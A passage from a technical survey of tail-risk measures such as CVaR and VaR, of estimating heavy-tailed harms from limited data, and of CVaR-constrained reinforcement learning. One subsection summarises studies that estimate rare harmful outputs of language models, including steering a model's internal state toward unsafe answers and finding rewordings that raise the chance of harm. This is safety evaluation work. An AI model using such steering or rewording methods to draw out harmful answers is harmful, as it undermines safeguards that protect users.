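The choice of weights also mattered in their experiments. On test prompts, their cost model rated 97% of responses as safe for the version with CVaR weights, 93% for a model trained with Safe RLHF, 92% for uniform weights and 88% for weight concentrated at VaR. The VaR figure varied by about ten points between training runs. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses were less helpful. On harmful prompts from another benchmark, a separate model rated its responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest. That difference is within the variation between training runs.

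### The worst case

The strictest option is to limit the worst case, which is the largest cost that has any positive probability. CVaR approaches this value as α goes to zero. In the running example the worst case is 1,000,000, and it would be the same if the catastrophe had a probability of one in a trillion. Making catastrophes rarer therefore doesn't lower the worst case unless it eliminates them. A limit below the cost of a catastrophe is useful where the designer can physically prevent the harm, for example by not authorising a trading system to place orders above a certain size. Otherwise, almost no useful system would pass.

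### The measures compared

| Measure | Depends on how bad the worst costs are | Finite when the mean is infinite | Finite for every heavy tail with a finite mean | Risk of a pool never exceeds the sum of the separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, always equal |
| VaR or chance constraint | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral, limited weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
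| Spectral, unlimited weights | Yes | No | Not always | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| EVaR | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Entropic risk fails the last test when harms occur together, because doubling a cost more than doubles its entropic risk. But by this measure, two people who face equal but separate risks are no worse off if each swaps half of their own risk for half of the other's.

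Among these measures, only VaR stays finite when the mean is infinite, because it doesn't depend on the size of the worst costs. Any measure that fully accounts for the largest harms is infinite when their average is infinite.

### Choosing a measure and a tail mass

If people can agree on what counts as a catastrophe, the designer should limit its probability. For instance, the rule could allow a cost of 500,000 or more in at most one run in 700,000. The running example passes, and the version with double the chance of catastrophe fails. This rule doesn't require a precise cost for the catastrophe, and it works for every tail index. But it doesn't limit how bad a catastrophe may be or how often smaller harms occur, so it needs a second limit, such as one on CVaR if the mean is finite.

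CVaR is the best default when severity varies and the designer has good reason to think the mean is finite. It is coherent, it remains finite for heavy tails with an index above 1, and it is easy to interpret as the average cost over the worst runs. The entropic measures suit costs with a known ceiling or a light tail. If the tail index might be 1 or less, a chance constraint is safer, because a finite CVaR would depend on the assumed ceiling, just as the mean would.

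The tail mass α should be smaller than the probability of the ordinary faults that would otherwise fill the tail, but larger than the probability of the catastrophe. In the running example, 0.001 is suitable and 0.1 is not. The 2.5% that bank regulators use is far too large for a harm that occurs once in a million runs. But a smaller α makes the risk measure harder to estimate, because fewer recorded runs fall in the tail.

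A designer can limit CVaR at more than one tail mass. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the minimization formula can enforce several such limits together, with a separate z for each. Suppose CVaR may be at most 25 at a tail mass of 0.1 and at most 150,000 at 0.00001. The running example meets both limits, with CVaRs of 20 and 100,090. The system without faults meets the first limit but not the second, because its CVaR at 0.00001 is 200,000.

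The designer also has to say whether "the worst 10%" refers to runs, days or years. Suppose the system in the running example makes a million independent runs a year. Its cost averages 2 million a year, and the worst tenth of years averages about 4.0 million, of which 1 million comes from faults and the rest from two or more catastrophes. For a system with no faults but double the chance of catastrophe, the worst tenth of years averages about 4.8 million. A tail mass of 0.1 can't distinguish the two systems when applied to single runs, but it can when applied to years, because a catastrophe is no longer rare over a million runs.

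## Estimating the tail from data

A designer who has chosen a tail measure still has to estimate it, and the runs with the highest costs are the least likely to appear in the data. Even the simplest estimate, the average recorded cost, is usually lower than the true expected cost.

### Why a clean record reassures too much

In the running example, a test of 1,000 runs misses the catastrophe 99.9% of the time, and the estimated mean is then near 1 when the true mean is 2. Estimates of CVaR fail in the same way. At a tail mass of 0.001, the estimate from 10,000 runs is the average of the worst ten. These are usually all faults, with no catastrophe among them, so the estimate is 100 when the true value is 1,099.90.

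A record without a catastrophe limits the probability of one. If a catastrophe has probability p in each run, the probability that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. After 1,000 runs without a catastrophe, the probability could still be 0.3% per run, and a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000,000 would then add 3,000 to the expected cost of each run.

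Showing that the probability is at most one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A system whose true rate is exactly one in a million passes that test only 5% of the time, so a system must be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. Distinguishing the running example from the version with double the chance of catastrophe takes about 18 million runs of each, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand repeats of one scenario provide little more evidence than one run if the scenario determines the outcome.

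Heavy tails slow the average down further. For a tail index a between 1 and 2, the typical error of a sample mean shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/a)):

| Cost | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Tail index 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Tail index 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much |

For the Pareto cost with index 1.1 and mean 2, the largest cost in 1,000 runs is typically about 135, and costs above that level account for 52% of the mean. In a million runs, the largest cost is typically about 72,000, and costs above that level still account for 28% of the mean.

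Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, show that one extreme value can pull the sample mean of a heavy-tailed quantity far too high, whereas the chance of falling short by a fixed amount declines exponentially with the amount of data. They study revenue, where the danger is overestimating the mean. With harm the danger is underestimating it, and the exponential decline in that risk can be very slow. For the Pareto cost above, the corresponding bound guarantees a chance below 5% of underestimating the mean by half only after about 12,000 runs, and of underestimating it by a tenth only after about 600 billion. They also examine averages that cap the largest observations, but these require a known limit on one of the distribution's moments, and with harms the cap discards the most important evidence.

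### Three diagnostics on one small record

The usual tools for recognising a heavy tail use only the largest costs. Suppose the six largest costs in 1,000 runs are 800, 400, 200, 150, 120 and 100.

A *quantile plot* compares the size of each cost with its rank. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) describes a version in which the i-th largest of m costs is plotted at horizontal coordinate −log(i/m) and vertical coordinate log(cost/smallest of the m costs). Under a power law, the points lie close to a straight line with slope 1/a. Here the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.20, so the index a is 0.84 and the mean is infinite. But the top two points largely determine the slope. If the two largest costs had been 600 and 300, the index would have been exactly 1.

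The *mean-excess plot* shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which larger costs exceed u. The line rises for a power law with a finite mean, stays flat for an exponential cost and falls for a cost with a maximum. Under a power law with tail index a, the average excess is u/(a − 1). At a threshold of 100, the excesses of 700, 300, 100, 50 and 20 average 234, so the estimate of a is 1 + 100/234 = 1.43. At a threshold of 200, the same calculation gives 1.5.

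This method cannot detect an infinite mean, because the recorded excesses always have a finite average, so the formula always gives an index above 1. When Ghosh and Resnick drew 50,000 values from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, the slope of the plot implied an index just above 1. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes an alternative that does not require a finite mean.

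The *Hill estimator* averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest costs and a threshold. The index is the reciprocal of that average:

(log 8 + log 4 + log 2 + log 1.5 + log 1.2) / 5 = 0.949, so a = 1/0.949 = 1.05.

Estimates from the same six numbers have now implied an infinite mean, a clearly finite one and a borderline case. Even if the tail is exactly Pareto, the 95% interval for the Hill estimate runs from 0.34 to 2.2, which includes values that imply an infinite mean and others that imply a finite variance.

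More data narrows that interval but leaves other errors:

- The estimator returns a positive, finite index for almost any data. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) demonstrates this with lognormal data, which have no power-law tail. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index* (2013) therefore warns against using plots of Hill estimates to establish that a tail is heavy.
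- Slow departures from a pure power law distort it. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 100,000 values with an index of 2 and an extra logarithmic factor, and no choice of threshold gave an estimate close to 2.
- It can make an infinite variance look finite. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* finds that it overestimates the index of stable distributions, a family of heavy-tailed distributions, when the true index is just below 2.
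- It depends on where the cost scale starts. Adding a fixed charge of 100 to every run doesn't change the tail, but it raises the estimate above from 1.05 to 1.59.

The mean-excess plot is also misleading for lognormal data. With 100,000 lognormal values, Ghosh and Resnick got apparent indices from about 4 to 4.7, and the curve that indicates lognormal data was hard to see in the plot.

None of these tools would help in the running example. A typical record contains about ten costs of exactly 100, so every ratio in the Hill formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the cost appears to have a ceiling of 100. The diagnostics use moderately large costs to predict very large ones, but the ordinary faults contain no information about a catastrophe if it has a different cause.

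### Extrapolating beyond the record

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates events larger than any on record. Its central result, as Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, present it, is that for a wide class of distributions the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(cost above u + x, given that it is above u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

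Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means the cost has an upper limit. The analyst chooses a threshold u, fits σ and ξ to the costs above it, and extrapolates the fitted curve to larger costs.

For a power law with index a, if k of n recorded costs exceed u, the cost exceeded with probability p is about u × (k/(np))^(1/a). In the small record, k is 5, n is 1,000 and u is 100, so the cost exceeded once in a million runs is about 100 × 5,000^0.949, or 325,000. Across the 95% interval for the index, this estimate ranges from 5,200 to 6.5 trillion.

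The theorem describes a limit, but every real threshold is finite. The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary costs but low enough to leave enough data to fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing it and apply many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. Different methods gave shape estimates from about 0.06 to 0.29, or tail indices from about 17 down to 3.4. One automatic rule based on the Hill estimator kept either 54 or 20 observations, depending on how many it could choose from.

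The estimated 100-year rainfall was much more stable under the standard fitting method. But that estimate used 139 years of data, whereas estimating a one-in-a-million event from 1,000 runs requires extrapolating a thousand times beyond the record. The simplest version of the method also assumes that observations don't cluster and that the process generating them doesn't change. A software update, a new group of users or an adversary who learns from failed attempts can suddenly change that process.

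### Records of real catastrophes

Data are scarce on the largest disasters, which matter most for estimating the tail. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* uses costs from 125 nuclear accidents and 6,599 wildfires. The standard error of a Hill estimate of the tail index a is roughly a/√k, where k is the number of costs above the threshold. An index of 0.65, in the middle of the range that Chen and Wang list for nuclear accidents, would have a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.93 if it were estimated from the 20 largest accidents. The whole interval is below 1, so it would support an infinite mean if the power law holds. But an index of 0.85, the figure for fighting wildfires in Alberta, can be distinguished from 1 only with about 120 or more costs above the threshold.

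Estimates of the tail index for pandemic deaths are also below 1. Population size limits the death toll, but the mean still depends heavily on the index. Suppose epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people follow a Pareto distribution up to a ceiling of 8 billion deaths. The average toll is about 40,000 with an index of 0.9, 390,000 with 0.7 and 5.7 million with 0.5. Medicine, travel and population have also changed so much that data from old epidemics may be of little use for predicting the next one.

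People disagree about whether the absence of a world war since 1945 reflects a lasting change or luck. By the rule of three, 81 years without one put the 95% upper limit on the yearly probability at 3.7%, or one war every 27 years. The two world wars began 25 years apart, which implies a rate slightly above that limit. The quiet period is therefore some evidence that the rate has fallen, but it is barely significant even if each year is treated as an independent trial, and two wars are too few to estimate the earlier rate well.

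### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can rerun a language model and inspect its internal state, which they can't do with a war. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods against known probabilities. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random token sequences, using three small models and eight input distributions. For each pairing of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

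Wu and Hilton's best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common. Each hit, meaning an input that triggers the output, is then weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts as a thousandth of a hit. A second approach, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of n recorded internal states into two parts and recombines them into n² artificial states, assuming the parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling returns zero if it finds no input that triggers the output. They corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

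Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for that correction by using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also tested a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the chain method was best on two of the three models and tied with the decomposition method on the third. When the score penalised underestimates more heavily, the decomposition method did best because it tends to overestimate. A safety bound needs a score that penalises underestimates more heavily, since an underestimate can lead to a dangerous system being approved.

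These tests concern single tokens, whereas harm usually depends on a whole response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that the model responds harmfully to each query, then uses extreme value theory to predict the highest p in a much larger set of queries. The method converts each p to a score of −log(−log p), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes tested, the method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal model of all the scores. The forecasts cover sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and assume that later queries come from the same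 distribution. Most of them also use the probability of one specific harmful text in place of the probability of any harmful response.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a language model gives a response an automated judge considers harmful. They shift the model's internal state to make it less safe, sample from this altered version and reweight the results to correct for the change. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Many ordinary samples were needed to find harmful answers. When asked once at its most predictable setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 random samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

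Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimate. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. 10,000 samples are too few to check the lower figure, and the comparison with ordinary sampling excluded requests for which those samples contained no harm. The judge's mistakes also limit the estimates. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, false flags will outnumber harmful answers by about 100 to 1.

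In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) sample whole completions with a bias towards unusual ones. They describe the field as still in its infancy.

### A bound from the mean and variance

Another approach avoids estimating the tail directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) analyses how noisy different estimates are relative to the quantity they measure. For a batch of N runs, the variance of an estimated violation rate p, divided by p², scales as 1/(pN). With 1,000 runs and a violation rate of one in a million, the standard deviation of the estimate is therefore about 32 times the rate. For CVaR at tail mass α, the corresponding ratio scales as 1/(αN).

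They instead use *Cantelli's inequality*, which needs only the mean μ and the variance σ²:

P(cost of at least μ + d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²), for any positive d.

No bound that uses only these two numbers can be tighter for every distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound's relative noise scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost, so the noise stays low even when violations are rare, as long as small costs are common.

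On three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on violations, policies trained with the Cantelli bound met the limit in 100%, 87% and 87% of training runs. Policies trained on the violation rate itself met it in 0%, 0% and 7%. The policies trained with the bound earned lower rewards, for example 81 instead of 203 on the first task. On two tasks their final versions didn't satisfy the Cantelli constraint, so its guarantee didn't apply, and their safety came from the margin between the constraint and the 2% limit. Assuming a bell curve on the same two tasks would have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of tens of thousands to millions.

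The bound requires a finite variance, so it doesn't apply to a power-law cost with an index of 2 or less. The formula still produces a number in that case, because a sample variance is always finite. The claim of low noise also requires a finite fourth moment, which for a power law means an index above 4, because without one the variance can't be estimated reliably.

Rare catastrophes make the tail hard to estimate even when every moment is finite. With the true mean and variance of the running example, Cantelli's bound on the probability of a cost of at least 1,000,000 is almost exactly the true value, one in a million. But a typical record of 1,000 runs has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, which give a bound of one in ten billion. Nearly all of the true variance comes from the catastrophe, so estimating that variance is about as hard as estimating how often catastrophes occur.

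### Reporting an unsettled tail

When the data can't settle the tail, the auditor should report what they exclude instead of a single mean. After 10,000 runs of the running example with no catastrophe, the average recorded cost is about 1 and the largest is 100. The 95% upper limit on the chance of anything worse is 0.03%. What that adds to the mean depends on a cost that the record doesn't contain:

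| Assumed cost of an unseen catastrophe | Most it could add to the mean |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300,000 |

A budget of 2 is therefore unproven in every row, even though the average is 1. The auditor should also state how the test runs differed from real use and which known causes of catastrophe never occurred during those runs.

If the record contains large costs, the auditor should report the estimated tail index at several thresholds, with intervals, and state how far any extrapolation goes beyond the data. If the intervals include 1, the auditor should give any mean or CVaR under several assumed cost ceilings, along with the estimated probability of exceeding particular costs.

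## Training an agent under a tail constraint

A training algorithm has to re-estimate the tail of the cost distribution after every change to the policy, whereas an auditor can estimate a finished system's tail once. The usual goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping the CVaR of a run's total cost within a budget b. Developers have tried learning from the worst runs in each batch, penalizing CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, predicting the whole distribution of future costs, and including the remaining budget in the agent's observations. Many algorithms combine two or three of these methods.

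### Learning from the worst runs

The most direct method samples a batch of runs, picks out the worst fraction α and makes the actions in those runs less likely. It follows the gradient

gradient of CVaR = (1/α) × E[max(cost − VaR, 0) × gradient of log P(run)],

where P(run) is the probability of the run under the current policy. Each run's weight is the amount by which its cost exceeds VaR, so runs outside the tail drop out. Moving the policy against this gradient makes the costly runs rarer.

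The estimate is noisy because it uses only the few runs in the worst fraction α of the batch. A batch of 1,000 runs has 100 in its worst tenth but only one in its worst thousandth. According to Hou and colleagues, the noise can grow in proportion to 1/α.

In the running example, VaR at α = 0.1 is 0, so each harmful run is weighted by its full cost. The CVaR gradient is then exactly ten times the gradient of the mean, so training on CVaR is the same as training on the mean with a larger multiplier. At α = 0.001, VaR is 100, so ordinary faults have no excess and only catastrophes contribute to the gradient. About 999 in 1,000 batches of this size contain no catastrophe and give an estimated gradient of zero. In the remaining batch, a single run gets a weight of 999,900, and the update makes every action in that run less likely, whether or not it contributed to the catastrophe.

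### Predicting the whole distribution

A *cost critic* is a network that predicts the future cost of taking an action, usually as an average. A distributional critic predicts percentiles of that cost instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines a distributional critic with a Lagrange multiplier on CVaR. The critic learns Z_u(s, a), the discounted future cost that the agent will stay within with probability u if it takes action a in state s.

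Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, incurs a cost c and moves to state s′, where its policy would take action a′. The algorithm draws two random levels u and u′ between 0 and 1 and calculates the error

δ = c + γ × Z_u′(s′, a′) − Z_u(s, a),

without the middle term if the run has ended. It then adjusts the critic to reduce

|u − 1[δ < 0]| × h(δ),

where 1[δ < 0] is 1 if δ is negative and 0 otherwise, and h is a function that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With u = 0.9, this loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, which pushes the estimate towards the 90th percentile. Averaging Z_u(s, a) over random levels between 1 − α and 1 gives an estimate of CVaR for each action.

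The policy then maximizes

E[Q(s, a) − w × log π(a | s) − λ × CVaR(s, a)],

where Q is the predicted future reward, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and w sets how strongly the algorithm encourages varied behaviour. Finally, the multiplier changes according to

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost of the worst fraction α of recent runs − b)).

This last step uses recorded costs, so violations that have already happened count even if the critic underestimates the tail. The policy step penalises the CVaR of the cost still to come from each state, while the multiplier responds to the CVaR of the total cost of finished runs. Tetteh and Fleming warn that these two CVaRs are related but not interchangeable.

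Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's percentiles have a root-mean-square error of e, its CVaR estimate is wrong by at most e/√α. In the running example, a critic trained on the faults but on no catastrophes has an e of about 1,000. All of that error lies in the top millionth of the distribution, so nobody can measure it before a catastrophe occurs. The method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the published results give only average costs, so they don't show whether the tail improved.

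An older method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), predicts only the mean and variance of future cost and assumes the cost follows a bell curve. In the running example, its CVaR is far too high at α = 0.1 (about 1,757, when the true value is 20) and far too low at α = one in a million (about 4,950, when the true value is 1,000,000).

### Why the best plan changes partway through

An agent that minimizes mean cost can plan backwards from the last step. The expected total is the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost, and the agent can ignore the cost so far because its next actions can't change it. The CVaR of the total doesn't split up this way, because whether a run belongs to the worst fraction depends on the cost of the whole run and on how the other runs turn out.

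Hau and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives a reward of 10. In state 1 it can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. Because the example uses rewards, CVaR is now the average over the lowest rewards, and the agent tries to maximize it.

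Suppose the agent maximizes CVaR over the worst 70% of outcomes. Before the start, the safe action has a CVaR of 2.9 and the risky one −7.1, so the agent plans to play safe. If it then reaches state 1 and recalculates, the safe action has a CVaR of 0 and the risky one 14.3, so it switches to the risky one. Before the start, the rewards of 10 from state 2 took up most of the worst 70% and left no room for the gains of 100. In state 1, those rewards are no longer possible, so some of the gains of 100 count.

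An agent that applies CVaR afresh at each step therefore abandons the plan that was best at the start. The per-state penalty in the previous algorithm has this problem because it depends only on outcomes from the current state onward.

### A decomposition that promises too much

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues published a method that was supposed to restore step-by-step planning by changing the tail mass along the way. If a state has ordinary probability p and a share ζ of the worst runs pass through it, the agent uses a tail mass of α × ζ/p in that state. This is correct for a fixed policy, where the overall CVaR is found by multiplying each state's CVaR by its ζ, adding the results, and taking the lowest sum over all permitted shares. The method then lets the agent choose the best action in each state for each possible share, and takes the lowest total.

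Hau and colleagues show that this last step is wrong. In their example with α = 0.5, the totals are:

| Share of the worst half that passes through state 1 | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all shares | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest number in its column, so the safe action is best, with a CVaR of 0. The decomposition gives 4, the lowest number in the last column, which no policy can achieve. It lets the agent switch actions depending on which runs turn out worst, but a real agent has to choose an action first, and its choice determines which runs are worst.

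The two actions tie at a share of 0.6, so the method can pick the risky action and report a CVaR of 4 when the true value is −14. A finer grid of tail masses doesn't help. Several later algorithms and work on motion planning for automated vehicles relied on the same step.

A similar decomposition for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed. One for VaR works, because its formula maximizes over the possible splits of the tail mass instead of minimizing. The agent's choice of action is also a maximization, and two maximizations can be done in either order.

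Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to inconsistent tail masses. They use a version of the example with three actions in state 1. With α = 0.5, the published algorithm reaches state 1 with a tail mass of 0.5 and takes action 2, although action 3 has the best CVaR. Under action 2, the worst half of all runs consists of every run through state 1, so the correct tail mass there is 1. But at a tail mass of 1, the algorithm's policy would take action 1. No set of tail masses fits both the policy and its worst runs, so the predicted CVaR is too high.

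Their second result is that a single policy based on the state and the current tail mass cannot always be optimal for every starting level of caution, whatever algorithm produces it. The prospect of such a policy was one attraction of the decomposition. In the three-action example, agents that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all need to reach state 1 with a tail mass of 0.5, but their best actions there are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

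### Nested measures and running totals

One reply to this problem is to change the objective. A *nested* risk measure applies CVaR at every step, to the current cost plus the risk of everything after it:

risk now = CVaR(cost now + risk from the next state).

If an agent applies CVaR recursively at each step, it can plan backwards from the last step, and its plan stays optimal as the run proceeds. However, this nested CVaR is not the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. Suppose a run has ten independent steps, each with a 10% chance of a fault that costs 100. With α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total cost is about 285. The nested CVaR is 1,000, the cost of a run in which every step fails, which happens about once in ten billion runs.

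The nested measure also depends on how the designer divides a run into steps. If a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000 happens in one step with probability one in a million, its nested risk at α = 0.1 is 10. If the same catastrophe requires six successive failures, each with probability one in ten, its nested risk is 1,000,000. The measure multiplies the catastrophe's weight by ten at each of the six steps, and so by a million overall, just as separate quantilizers multiply its probability. The result can't be compared with a budget for whole runs, though a designer who fears long chains of small failures may welcome the extra weight.

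The other reply keeps the objective and gives the agent more information. It uses the fact that CVaR is the minimum over z of z + E[max(total cost − z, 0)]/α. The designer fixes a threshold z and adds to the state an allowance that starts at z and falls by the cost of each step. The agent then tries to minimize the expected amount by which total cost exceeds z. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives the version for rewards and notes that ordinary backward planning solves the problem for each threshold. A search over thresholds then gives the best CVaR.

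To see why the allowance matters, suppose z is 20 and the agent's last choice is between a certain cost of 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0:

| Cost so far | Expected overshoot, certain 9 | Expected overshoot, gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | Certain 9 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | Gamble |

An agent that doesn't know its cost so far can't get both the second and third rows right. In Hau and colleagues' two-state example, this method correctly chooses the safe action and gives a CVaR of 0, and they confirm that their criticism doesn't apply to it.

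Planning with a running total takes more computation, since the state now contains a number that can take any value, and the solution holds for only one α. A running total is still the better choice when the designer's budget applies to the total cost of a run. It doesn't make rare harms easier to learn about, because the expected overshoot still depends on the probability of a catastrophe.

### Tests on simulated robots

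After their audit of standard algorithms, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether stricter constraints could fix the tails. They trained 38 policies on two navigation tasks, one run per configuration, with constraints from four families:

| Family | Runs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | 13 | A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The agent pursues reward where it expects none and avoids violations elsewhere. |
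| Budget as state | 4 | The agent sees what fraction of its budget is left. Once it overspends, a penalty replaces its reward. |
| Tail-driven multiplier | 12 | λ responds to the worst of the last ten episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. |
| Quantile critic | 9 | A critic predicts 32 percentiles of future cost for each action, and the policy avoids actions with a bad upper tail. |

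None of them worked. On PointGoal1, as the penalties on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still cost more than about 130 against a budget of 25. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero and the worst tenth cost between 200 and 420. This is odd, because a robot that stood still, clear of every hazard, would presumably meet the budget.

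They then built a method called OQ-SAC, which has a critic for the cost distribution and explores optimistically. While collecting data, the agent shifts each action towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost, and it gives uncertain estimates the benefit of the doubt. The policy itself is trained on a penalty for the predicted CVaR, with a fixed multiplier for each task. These are the results, with SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, for comparison:

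| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
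| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

The first four are locomotion tasks, in which a robot must run or walk within a speed limit. In three of them, OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within budget on every training seed. In the other, Walker2d, it did so on four of five seeds, and the fifth came close, at 28.3. It failed on all four navigation tasks, and on three of those its tail was worse than SAC-Lagrangian's.

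CVaR does not explain the successes. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only mean cost, and it was safe on every seed in both tasks where they tried it, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper it had a higher return than the full method, 1,246 against 877, and a slightly lower tail cost. A version with CVaR but without optimistic exploration was also safe on both tasks. They never removed CVaR and optimistic exploration together, and every version kept the fixed multiplier and trained its critics more often on costly steps, either of which may have mattered more. In a single run on Ant, a multiplier that adjusted during training produced a final policy with a return of −628, compared with about 2,656 for the fixed one.

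Their own explanation is that training can control the tail only if the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC could do this in locomotion, where all of its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes in one test stayed within budget, with high returns. On PointButton1, some safe episodes also had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The type of harm may also matter, since a running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down, while a navigating robot has to find its way around hazards in a new layout each time.

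The study can't separate these explanations, because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. Varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 didn't resolve this, because the test used a single seed and exceeded the budget even with one hazard. As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. Only 16 of the 38 constrained runs have comparable measurements after training, and most of the later results use three seeds. OQ-SAC's multipliers were also chosen separately for each task, and its penalty covers the worst quarter of predicted costs, whereas the test covers the worst tenth. These methods didn't control the tail in navigation, but the results don't establish whether another method could.

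### More favourable results

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang et al., 2026) tests a method that adds the remaining allowance to the state and uses a distributional critic. The robot had to cross an arena with eight obstacles. In simulation, it reached its goal in 98.3% of trials and collided in 1.7%, while the best competing method, which constrains average cost, succeeded in 90% and collided in 4%. Reducing the tail mass from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1 raised the simulated success rate from 86% to 90% and then to 98.3%. On a physical robot, success fell to 90% and collisions rose to 8% over 500 trials.

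That is encouraging evidence for cautious training, but weaker evidence for a CVaR constraint. He et al. report average costs and collision rates, but not CVaR. Their multiplier responds to the sum of the estimated VaR and the average cost, which can be far below CVaR. In the running example with α = 0.1, that sum is 2 and CVaR is 20. Episodes also end at the first collision, so costs can't build up in a few terrible episodes as they can in Safety-Gymnasium.

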